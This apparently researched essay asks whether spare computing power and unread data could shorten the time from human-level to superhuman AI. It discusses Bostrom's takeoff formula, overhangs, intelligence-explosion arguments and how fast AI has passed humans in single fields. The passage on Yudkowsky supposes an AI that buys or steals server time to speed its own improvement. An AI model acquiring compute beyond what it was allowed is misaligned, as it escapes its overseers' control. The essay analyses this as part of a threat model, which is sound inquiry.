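# Could existing computing power and Google-scale data shorten the time from human-level to superhuman AI?

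## What are human-level and superhuman AI, and what lies between them?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) does most intellectual work about as well as a competent professional. Superhuman AI greatly exceeds the best humans, either in a single field such as chess (narrow superhuman AI) or in nearly all fields (general superhuman AI, or superintelligence). Narrow superhuman AI has existed for decades, but nobody has built superintelligence. Researchers disagree about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, with scenarios ranging from minutes to centuries.

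One argument for a short interval between human-level and superhuman AI is that a large technology company would already have enough computers to run many copies of a human-level AI, and access to a large share of everything people have written, from which the AI could learn. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and Google's co-founder Larry Page discussed the company's data and computers in 2012, in talks about building AI. To judge the argument, we need to know where the interval begins and ends, and what would drive improvement during it.

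### Where the interval begins and ends

Most definitions of human-level and superhuman AI compare the machine with people, but they differ over which people and how many tasks. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a widely used scale in 2023. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such definitions, a competent system on this scale performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. The scale also separates narrow systems from general ones. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected in 2025 that generality comes in degrees and replaced the two categories with five.

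AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, shows why level and breadth need separate measures. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. Even this clear case is open to dispute. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places AlphaGo one level lower on the same scale, at "virtuoso" (the 99th percentile).

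For general systems, the thresholds shift much more. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets human level at the median human's performance on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than a competent professional's. For superintelligence, the report requires a system to reliably beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work on one problem for ten years, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to 2010 technology so that they can't win by building a superintelligence first. A system at expert level in every field, but no higher, would fall between the two thresholds.

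It is hard to say where human-level AI begins, because the abilities of 2026's systems are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues cite hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an AI produced in a single batch, and the port of a 500,000-line code base to another programming language in under two weeks. No human professional works at that rate. Yet they judge that current models are not general enough to count as human-level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) separately tested the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as induction and associative memory. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 lacked many core abilities despite strong results on difficult benchmarks. The models' scores are out of date, but testing abilities separately helps explain how a machine can outdo specialists and still fall short of an ordinary person.

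Suppose, for illustration, that AI reaches professional standard in eight of ten kinds of intellectual work in 2028 and in the last two in 2036, and that general superhuman AI follows in 2038. The interval from human-level to superhuman AI is then ten years if human level requires most kinds of work, but two years if it requires all of them. A stricter definition of human level shortens the interval without any change in AI's progress. It also means that the first "human-level" AI will already be far above people at most things.

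Real forecasts also change with the definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two questions from one large survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues add that even under a single definition, wording alone can shift an estimate by ten to fifteen years. They use a third threshold themselves, which is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level.

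### Bostrom's account of the interval

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known analysis of the interval in chapter 4 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His interval begins when a machine matches a representative adult who has the information and tools available in a developed country. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above humanity's combined intellectual capability. He fixes both standards at their 2014 levels so that they do not rise as people get better tools.

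Bostrom calls the transition from human-level to superhuman AI a takeoff and distinguishes three speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time to try out policies and build new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people could rely only on preparations they had already made. He did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought a fast or moderate one more likely.

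His reasoning runs through a simple formula:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It can come from the project's staff, the rest of the world, or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. "Crossover" is Bostrom's term for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

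In the simpler of his two cases, recalcitrance is a constant *k* and the system supplies all the optimisation power, which equals its intelligence *I*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, and intelligence grows exponentially.

The other case assumes a constant outside effort *c* and a capability *I* that doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. Constant effort produces steady doubling only if recalcitrance is inversely proportional to capability, which gives d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. At crossover the system's effort equals the outside effort, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months. Capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months, and at 18 months the equation makes it infinite. Bostrom notes that physical limits would prevent this.

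Those dates follow from an assumption about how recalcitrance changes, which nobody has measured for a human-level AI. Bostrom treats the formula as qualitative until someone specifies its terms. One participant in *Superintelligence 6*, a post and discussion for an online reading group on the book, asked why the formula should be a quotient. The post itself raises a doubt about the period before crossover, because either ordinary fast progress would already have to be explosive then or crossover would have to be close.

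It uses Google to show how distant crossover can be. If Google's employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching, making the search engine 10% faster would save them 0.05% of their working time. Google would then make its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. A 10% improvement in Google's products would speed up the company by close to 10% only if those products did most of its employees' work.

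### Hardware overhang and content overhang

Bostrom argues that an AI's overall recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve, could be low even if its algorithms are hard to improve, because people can also give it more hardware or more to read. He calls a stock of such resources an "overhang" if it built up before the AI could use it.

A hardware overhang exists if, when human-level AI arrives, there is already enough computing power to run far more copies of it or to run it far faster. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) describes the alternative, in which the software comes before cheap hardware, so the first powerful AI is expensive and therefore rare. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports that researchers use the term in several senses, and suggests that the best candidate for a standard meaning is how much developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That meaning concerns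 capacity to train a bigger model, whereas Bostrom and AI Impacts mean capacity to run an existing one.

A content overhang is recorded knowledge, such as the internet, that an AI could absorb quickly once it can understand it. (*Takeoff*, a textbook chapter, uses the related term "data overhang" for an abundance of data that existing algorithms cannot yet use well.) Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It counts as human-level overall because its quick thinking and good memory roughly make up for how little it knows. A few weeks later, without any change to its algorithms, it has read the Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent.

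In the formula, both overhangs lower recalcitrance because a large gain takes little design effort. They can also raise optimisation power if the extra copies or the better-informed system work on AI research. The possible gain depends on the starting point. Bostrom estimated that a million dollars would buy a thousandfold expansion for a system that first ran on a personal computer, and that a system already filling a supercomputer would be far more expensive to expand.

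### How present systems learn, and what they cost to run

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that together store what it has learned. The network takes in and produces tokens, which are small units of data. In text, a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. This stage depends mainly on material that people have already recorded. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For this stage, developers have to supply the tasks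 and a reliable way to score the attempts.

In the reading-group discussion of Bostrom's fast reader, one commenter asked why a human-level AI that reads at great speed would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. The commenter also doubted that cheap and useful hardware would still be unused. Another participant replied that the ability to use these resources might appear suddenly, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the jump. Pretraining supports the first commenter's objection about reading, since models are trained on much of the public internet long before they reach human level. A better learner might still get more out of the same text.

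Compute, the usual shorthand for computing power, can be measured in chips, in the electricity they draw, or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). Training compute is the computing power used to make a model, and inference compute is what is used to run it. Using more inference compute can also improve the answers, because many current models write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they reply.

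Two rules of thumb connect these quantities. To process a token, a network multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total, which makes about 2 operations per parameter. Training needs a further calculation to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about 4 more. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, therefore:

- training costs about 6 × *N* × *D* operations;
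- generating one token costs about 2 × *N* operations.

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train and 2 × 10¹¹ to generate a token. The same amount of compute used for training could therefore generate 3 × 10¹³ tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. This ratio is the same for a model of any size because *N* cancels out. The rules are rough because they leave out the extra work that very long inputs require, and because chips often run less efficiently when generating text than when training. For networks that activate only some of their parameters for each token, *N* should include only the active ones.

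Better algorithms get more performance from the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues combine three yearly growth factors over the past decade: about 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, meaning the fall in compute needed to reach a given performance. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". They stress that each factor is uncertain.

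### Arriving sooner and moving on faster

Growth of this kind may well bring human-level AI closer, but whether it also shortens the time from there to superintelligence is a separate question. Bostrom pointed out that someone can believe human-level AI is a very long way off and still expect superintelligence soon after it.

In a hypothetical forecast without some resource, human-level AI arrives in 2040 and general superhuman AI in 2050. If developers use the resource throughout the 2030s, both might come five years earlier, leaving the interval at ten years. If the resource becomes usable only once AI reaches human level, the first date stays at 2040 but the second might move to 2044, shortening the interval to six years. Early use could even lengthen the interval. An AI that reached human level in 2035 by using all the available data and computing power would have no easy gains left from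 either, so superhuman AI might not follow until 2047, three years earlier than without the resource but twelve years after human-level AI.

A better model from a larger training run is therefore evidence that compute and data bring human-level AI sooner, but it is not evidence about how long the step from human-level to superhuman AI will take. Compute and data could shorten that step only if some of either is still unused when human-level AI arrives, or if an AI can do something with them that its predecessors could not.

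## Why were Google-scale data and computing expected to speed AI up?

In July 2012 Kurzweil met Page, then Google's chief executive, to discuss his forthcoming book *How to Create a Mind*. He told Page that he wanted to start a company to build a truly intelligent computer, one that could understand language and draw inferences from it. MIT Technology Review reported in 2013 that it soon became obvious the project would need "Google-scale data and computing power". Page offered to try to get him some access, but warned that this would be very difficult for an independent company and suggested he join Google instead. Kurzweil, who had only worked for his own companies, started there in January 2013 as a director of engineering.

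His aims at Google were narrower than the book's title suggests. He wanted computers to understand enough language to improve search and question answering. He planned to draw on the Knowledge Graph, Google's catalogue of some 700 million topics, people and places, and he doubted that he would ever finish. This work therefore bears on how soon capable AI arrives. Other writers argued that AI would improve quickly after reaching human level.

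### Page's case for raw computing

Page had favoured computing power over ideas for years. *Google and AI* (Modha, 2007) describes a lecture in which he predicted that AI would take a lot of computation and not so many clever algorithms. He reasoned that human DNA, which holds the instructions for building a brain, is only about 600 megabytes when compressed, so the brain's algorithms were "probably not that complicated".

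That inference has a gap, because a short program can still be very hard to find. DNA also specifies only a newborn brain, which then learns from years of experience. A firm with a lot of data might hope to supply that experience, but it would still need the program.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had a more empirical reason for the same emphasis. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power and memory in the 2020s.

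Ben Goertzel, who ran a small company trying to build general AI, visited Google in 2007 and came away unconvinced that its resources would be enough. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) granted that the firm could start such a project whenever it liked, at a cost that was trivial for a firm with its resources. But he thought general AI was a conceptual problem about how cognition works, whereas Google hired for coding skill and approached AI through masses of data. He also doubted that Google was trying. As he remembered it, Google's director of research, Peter Norvig, joked that he had entered "human-level intelligence" in the firm's planning software for 2030, after modifying the software to accept a date that far ahead.

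### The network trained on YouTube

In June 2012, a month before Kurzweil's meeting with Page, Google's researchers announced a result that seemed to support Page. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* (2012), Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford explained that image-recognition systems usually learned from pictures that people had labelled. Labelling took a lot of work, but the web held vast numbers of unlabelled pictures. Most neural networks of the time had between 1 and 10 million connections, because larger ones needed so much computing power. Dean and Ng suspected that a much larger network would be more accurate.

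*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato et al., 2011) describes training a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabeled images, each a frame from a different YouTube video. The network learned to encode each image in a way that let it reconstruct the original. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. On one of those machines, it would have taken about eight years, assuming the work divided perfectly.

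The researchers then looked for single artificial neurons that responded to particular things. The best one for faces was right 81.7% of the time on a test set where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Other neurons responded to cats and to human bodies. In a network with only one layer, the best face neuron scored 71%.

In a control experiment, the team removed every training image in which a standard program detected a face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, about the same as a simple filter's. Using the same computers and nearly as much data did not make up for the missing faces.

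The network was then trained further on labelled pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, and its accuracy surprised other researchers. It picked the right category out of 22,000 for 15.8% of the pictures, while random guessing would have scored less than 0.005%. This was a 70% relative improvement on the previous best, which must therefore have been about 9%. (MIT Technology Review rounds the 15.8% to 16% and attributes it to YouTube images, but Le and colleagues measured it on ImageNet.) The magazine reports that accuracy rose above 50% with 1,000 broader categories.

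It is hard to divide this gain between computing power, data and ideas. The team used a larger network and larger images than usual, along with a great deal of unlabelled data. The network's design mattered too. When the researchers removed the layers that even out local contrast, the face neuron's accuracy dropped to 78.5%. Dileep George, co-founder of the start-up Vicarious, roughly estimated that at least 80% of AI's recent advances came from more computer power. Geoffrey Hinton, who had found a more efficient way to train layered networks in 2006, told MIT Technology Review, "You need lots of computational resources to make the ideas work at all." If he was right, a shortage of either computing power or ideas will hold up progress. Google paid for both, and in March 2013 it bought a start-up that Hinton had co-founded.

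Even Ng was unsure that scale would be enough. In *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (Markoff, 2012), he described the method as letting "the data speak". He said it would be fantastic if researchers only had to run current algorithms at a larger scale, but his gut feeling was that they did not yet have the right algorithm. The experiment could not settle this because its network was tiny compared with the human visual cortex, which by Le and colleagues' count has a million times as many neurons and synapses.

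Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and the machine-learning company Numenta, had a more basic objection. "Google's attitude is: lots of data makes up for everything," he told MIT Technology Review. He thought deep learning, which trains networks with many layers, failed to account for time, because people learn from sequences. In a funny cat video, for example, the motion is what matters.

The YouTube network used only a single frame from each video, so it lost the motion. But Google's full videos still contained the motion, and a network designed for sequences could have learned from it with more computing power. Hawkins's example therefore shows that a firm can own the right data and still lack a model that can learn from them, not that data and computers are of little use.

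### The argument about the interval

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Between 2010 and 2014, several writers discussed what resources such an explosion could draw on, including large stocks of computers.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common forecast that cheap hardware would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades and that the software would probably follow within another two decades, giving human-level AI before 2060. Sandberg (2010) summarized their work in *Why early singularities are softer*, considering what would happen if hardware or software were the bottleneck.

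If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine large enough to run it, such as Sandberg's example of a future counterpart to "the Google servers". The AI uses most of that machine, leaving little room for more copies, so further progress depends on the growth of hardware. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep improving while researchers look for the right algorithms. By the time they find them, there is a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power is available than one copy of the AI needs. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, for example, a twenty-year delay would let the same budget run about a thousand copies.

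Shulman and Sandberg linked the date of human-level AI to how quickly AI would improve afterwards. An early arrival suggests that software was easy and hardware scarce, so the takeoff would be gradual, while a late one suggests hard software, plentiful hardware and a sudden takeoff. Sandberg leaned towards software as the bottleneck because a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 and a twentyfold increase in computer scientists had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent. He wrote before the YouTube network and the other deep-learning results of 2012, which strengthened the case for hardware.

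Salamon (2011) made a similar case, noting that biological brains, unlike software, run at a fixed rate. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the spare hardware a "computing overhang" and pointed out that the copies could quickly outnumber people.

However, a large population of AIs would not necessarily produce better AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered the main unsolved problem to be "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further an AI improves by putting its gains back into improving itself. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it leads to fewer than one.

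The growth rate also depends on how soon the new neutrons appear. In Enrico Fermi's 1942 reactor, the first to sustain a chain reaction, *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because it could not sustain itself without the 0.6% of neutrons that came out after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

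Yudkowsky's comparison shows why existing computers matter so much to the argument. An AI that can buy or steal time on existing servers can use its gains almost immediately, while one that needs new chip factories has to wait years to benefit from its work.

He sketched three outcomes:

- In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1 because results grow only with the logarithm of effort. Raising the effort from 10 units to 10 million then multiplies the result by only seven, and putting that result back into research adds almost nothing.
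- In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, which might eventually double in size every month to every year.
- In the "explosion", *k* is far above 1 and a single AI pulls ahead within a short time.

Yudkowsky defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, partly on the grounds that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could. He admitted that nobody knew well how hard it would be to improve a general AI. Evolution is weak evidence on that point, because engineers or AIs may find different things difficult.

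Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added data to the argument with the idea of a content overhang, which is existing text that an AI has not yet read. Reading that text, like using spare hardware, offers a large gain for little design effort. Each gain comes only once, so after the AI has taken over the spare machines and learned what it can from the text, further improvement has to come from other sources.

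### The argument in five premises

Together, the case for Google's resources and the case for a short interval rest on five premises:

1. Computing power and data are scarce in AI research, and ideas are not.
2. A large firm holds a stock of computing power and data that it can turn to AI at once.
3. A human-level AI runs on a small part of that stock.
4. Existing data contain what superhuman performance needs.
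5. More copies of an AI, or faster ones, turn into better AI.

Nobody needs all five to believe that Google-scale resources bring human-level AI sooner, or to believe that they shorten the interval.

| Premise | To bring human-level AI sooner | To shorten the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computing power and data are scarce, ideas are not | Needed | Not needed |
| 2. A large firm can turn its stock to AI at once | Needed | Needed |
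| 3. Human-level AI runs on a small part of the stock | Not needed | Needed if the gain comes from spare computers |
| 4. Existing data contain what superhuman performance needs | Needed only in a weaker form: the data must be enough for human level | Needed if the gain comes from unused data |
| 5. More or faster copies turn into better AI | Not needed | Needed if the gain comes from spare computers |

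If AI is held back by a lack of computers and data, a firm that has both will reach human-level AI sooner, even if its first such system needs all of the firm's computers. Either spare computers or unread data could be enough to shorten the time from human-level to superhuman AI. The firm could use spare computers to run more copies of the AI, which would speed up progress even without new data if the copies did useful research. A single copy could also improve by reading data it hasn't yet seen, as with Bostrom's fast reader.

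The interval between human-level and superhuman AI could be short even if ideas were scarce beforehand. In Sandberg's software-limited case, hardware builds up because researchers are short of ideas. Until human-level AI exists, a firm has to hire people to supply those ideas, but afterwards it could run more researchers on its own computers.

This makes the first and third premises hard to reconcile. If computing power was the scarce input, developers had good reason to use all they could get, and the first human-level AI would leave little to spare. Both premises could still hold if training the AI takes far more computing power than running it. Training might take an entire data centre for months, while one copy of the finished AI runs on a small part of it. Computing power would then go from scarce to plentiful as soon as human-level AI arrives. Sandberg's dilemma leaves out this possibility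 because it covers only the hardware needed to run the AI.

The premise that a large firm can turn its existing data and computers to AI at once seems the safest of the five, though "at once" is a little strong. Google already had the machines for the YouTube network, but its engineers still had to write software that split each copy of the network across 169 of them and kept five copies in step during training. Goertzel's doubts about the firm's culture also apply, since a company can have the money and the computers without choosing to build general AI or hiring people who know how.

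Existing data are probably enough for superhuman performance in some fields but not in others. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on human experts and found that practice builds skill only where people get good feedback. Weather forecasters improve because they soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts often never find out. An AI might therefore gain little expertise from reading everything such analysts had written. Sotala still thought it plausible that AI could become a dominant actor within days or weeks, because even if prediction has limits, people may be far from reaching them.

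Researchers still disagree about whether running more or faster copies of an AI would lead to better AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns, while Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that today's tools limit how much research effort can be used at once. Sandberg made a similar point in 2010, writing that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 working on the same problem for ten. Running each AI ten times as fast would avoid having to divide up the work, but the AI would still have to wait for the results of one experiment before planning the next.

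## How fast has AI passed the human range in single fields?

Nobody has seen a general AI go from human level to superhuman, but AI has overtaken the best humans in several single fields. For each field, researchers can measure a crossing time, which is the number of years AI took to get from a lower mark, such as a beginner's or an average adult's performance, to an upper mark, usually the best human's.

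Most crossing times measure how long AI took to go from beginner level to the level of the best human. The interval between human-level and superhuman AI runs from a competent professional to far above the best human, so the years AI spent getting from beginner to professional are little evidence of how long that interval would be.

### How the choice of marks changes the answer

Chess has the best records because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Beginners are rated around 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882.

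AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. The count starts with a program that Moravec rated at about 800 without giving a source. It ends when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2,902, passing Garry Kasparov's 2,851. Ending the count in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match, gives 40 years. The Internet Chess Club (2025) dates the first wins over human beginners to 1967, and starting there would cut ten years from either figure.

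Raising the lower mark shortens the crossing much more. The average player has a rating of about 1,500, and according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a program on a small home processor had already reached 1,631 in 1984. Rybka came 22 years later. In a 2017 review of progress in several fields, the blogger srconstantin rates the engines of the late 1990s at 2,412. That is above the usual professional level of 2,200, so going from strong professional to best in the world took roughly a decade or less.

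The choice of starting point matters even more in Go. Scott Alexander gives two in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. In 1997 the program Handtalk beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and about twenty years later a program beat the champion Lee Sedol. But as late as September 2015, no program had beaten any professional in an even game. Counted from then, AI took six months to pass the human range.

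### The record in six fields

AI Impacts has studied several fields in this way. The table gives its dates, with the years worked out from them.

| Field | Lower mark | Upper mark | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts (checkers) | Beats novices, about 1956 | Chinook takes the world title, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | About 800 Elo, 1957 | Rybka at 2,902 Elo, 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Better than beginners by 1987 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 |
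| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below specialists, 1996 | Level with eight specialists, 2016 | 20 |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beats new players, 1998 | AlphaStar beats a strong professional 5–0, 2018 | About 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 84.7% right, against 81% for untrained people, 2012 | 95.5% right, against 94.9% for a trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Some of these marks are uncertain. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, though its upper mark is more certain. AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie in May 2017 did not prove it was the better player overall, but that October a new version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. If the May version could win even 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one would win more than half against him.

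In draughts, Chinook won the title because the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew with cancer after six drawn games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* counts the program as close to his level, though it never won a match against him. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) bases the lower end of the human range on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The upper end is a professional who finished around 13th in that year's standings, so AI may have taken longer to surpass the best human.

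Image recognition has the shortest time to cross the human range and some of the weakest marks for where that range begins and ends. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) bases its lower mark on five people, AI Impacts staff and a few friends, and its upper mark on a single trained annotator. The test counted an answer as right if the correct label was among five guesses. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, later spent a year comparing models with five trained people, using labels that allow for more than one object in a picture. Only models from 2020 matched the best of the five, so by that standard the crossing took eight years. People were still ahead on the 590 object categories.

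The eye-disease case starts closest to professional level, yet it was slow. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compares programs with specialists who, on average, caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%. Three later programs cleared only 59% to 77% of healthy eyes. In late 2016 a Google system caught 97.5% of cases and cleared 93.4% of healthy eyes. (Johnson's summary gives about ten years, but these dates are twenty apart.)

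Going from professional level to the top took months in Go, up to a decade in chess and two decades in this branch of medicine. Getting far beyond the best human took more time. The best chess program had a rating of 3,558 in July 2020, 14 years after Rybka passed Kasparov. By the Elo formula, it would score about 98% of the points against Carlsen at his peak. The lead in Go was smaller but came much sooner. Five months after the match against Ke Jie, the new version was beating the old one in about eight of every nine games.

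### Mathematics since 2023

Mathematics is the latest field in which AI has moved through the human range, and it did so faster than in any of the board games. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. That was enough for a silver medal, but the systems took up to three days on a problem, and people first had to translate the questions into formal language. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 within the contestants' time limit, which was enough for gold, though some students scored higher.

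AI began solving research problems soon afterwards. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics test by the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best Tier 4 score had risen from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 97.6%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from different problem sets, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Faulty problems may have lowered the early score, but they could explain a score of 5% only if nearly all the original Tier 4 problems were faulty.

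The economics blog Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as writing that in 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The Millennium Prizes are million-dollar awards for solving famous mathematical problems. Patel says that wherever people can check the answers and give an AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best "within a few years".

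Patel prematurely treats the prize problem as solved. He presumably means OpenAI's September 2026 claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, waits at least two years after publication and requires that mathematicians generally accept the proof, so it could not confirm the result before late 2028. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same model. According to The Next Web, many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what mathematicians intended.

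Patel's lower mark is also very low, since most adults can add four-digit numbers on paper. But raising it does not lengthen the time AI took to cross the human range. AI went from a silver medal among gifted students to a nearly perfect score on research problems in just over two years. Mathematicians also choose which questions to ask and build theories around them, which FrontierMath does not measure.

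### Is the human range narrow or wide?

People read this record in two ways. Yudkowsky set out one in 2008, in *My Childhood Role Model*. He argued that the whole human range, from the village idiot to Einstein, is a narrow band on a scale that includes mice, chimps and possible machines. The range seems wide to us because we only deal with other humans, but the village idiot's brain has the same parts as Einstein's, and a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either. Alexander suggests that AI, after decades of slow progress through animal levels of intelligence, might therefore match an average person one day and Einstein the next.

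Grace argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015) that the similarity of human brains does not show that AI will pass quickly through the human range. She imagines a yard of rocket cars built to the same design, some very fast and others barely moving because a part has broken. Repairing a broken car takes an afternoon because someone has already done the design work. An engineer whose home-made car can just keep up with the slowest has not done that work, so should not expect to match the fastest soon. Similarly, a less able person may have the same brain design as a genius but more harmful mutations. Such mutations appear in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability whether or not the design was hard to improve.

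This argument also limits what her side can claim, because if mutations make people differ in any case, a wide spread of human ability doesn't prove that AI will take long to cross it. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts this and relies more on how long AI has taken to cross the human range in single fields, and on signs that top performers are many times better than mediocre ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100.

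Alexander had once found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and Grace's data on chess and Go changed his mind. His essay looks for an explanation and tries several:

- Human brains may be so specialised for other things that they play chess very inefficiently, like a powerful computer on which a child can only build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Bad players would then be close to the bottom of the scale. But driving uses the abilities that brains evolved for, and when he wrote, self-driving cars had been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers.
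- AI may be far above people at some parts of a task and far below at others, and only average out at human level. He found it surprising that the average should land in the human range so often.
- Humans may be so far ahead of other animals that even the differences among them are large. If mice score 10, chimps 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200, an AI that took five years to reach chimp level might need about fifty more to pass Einstein.

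Alexander thought the last explanation fitted the data best, though he found it shocking. It also gives a reason to doubt that the interval from human-level to superhuman AI would be long. Evolution got from something like a chimp to humans quickly, so if the gap is that large, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. AI could then cross the human range slowly and still speed up above it.

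Part of the dispute comes from confusing how well people learn with how much they have learned, a distinction Matthew Barnett draws in *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*. Carlsen would easily beat an ordinary player mainly because he has practised for hours a day since he was five, and people with equal practice would differ much less. If so, the human range is narrow for learning ability and wide for competence. AI's position depends on which one we measure. AlphaGo reached Lee Sedol's level, but it needed about a hundred million games to do so, while he had played about 50,000.

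Barnett's distinction supports starting the interval between human-level and superhuman AI at the level of a competent professional rather than a beginner. A professional has already had the practice, so the interval leaves out the long time AI takes to get from beginner to professional level. AI's slow progress through the human range in board games is therefore weaker evidence for a long interval than it looks, but the twenty years in eye disease still count as evidence for one.

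### What drove the crossings

Computers, methods and data were all improving during the periods when AI crossed the human range. This matters to a firm that wants to know how far AI can go on the computers it already owns alone.

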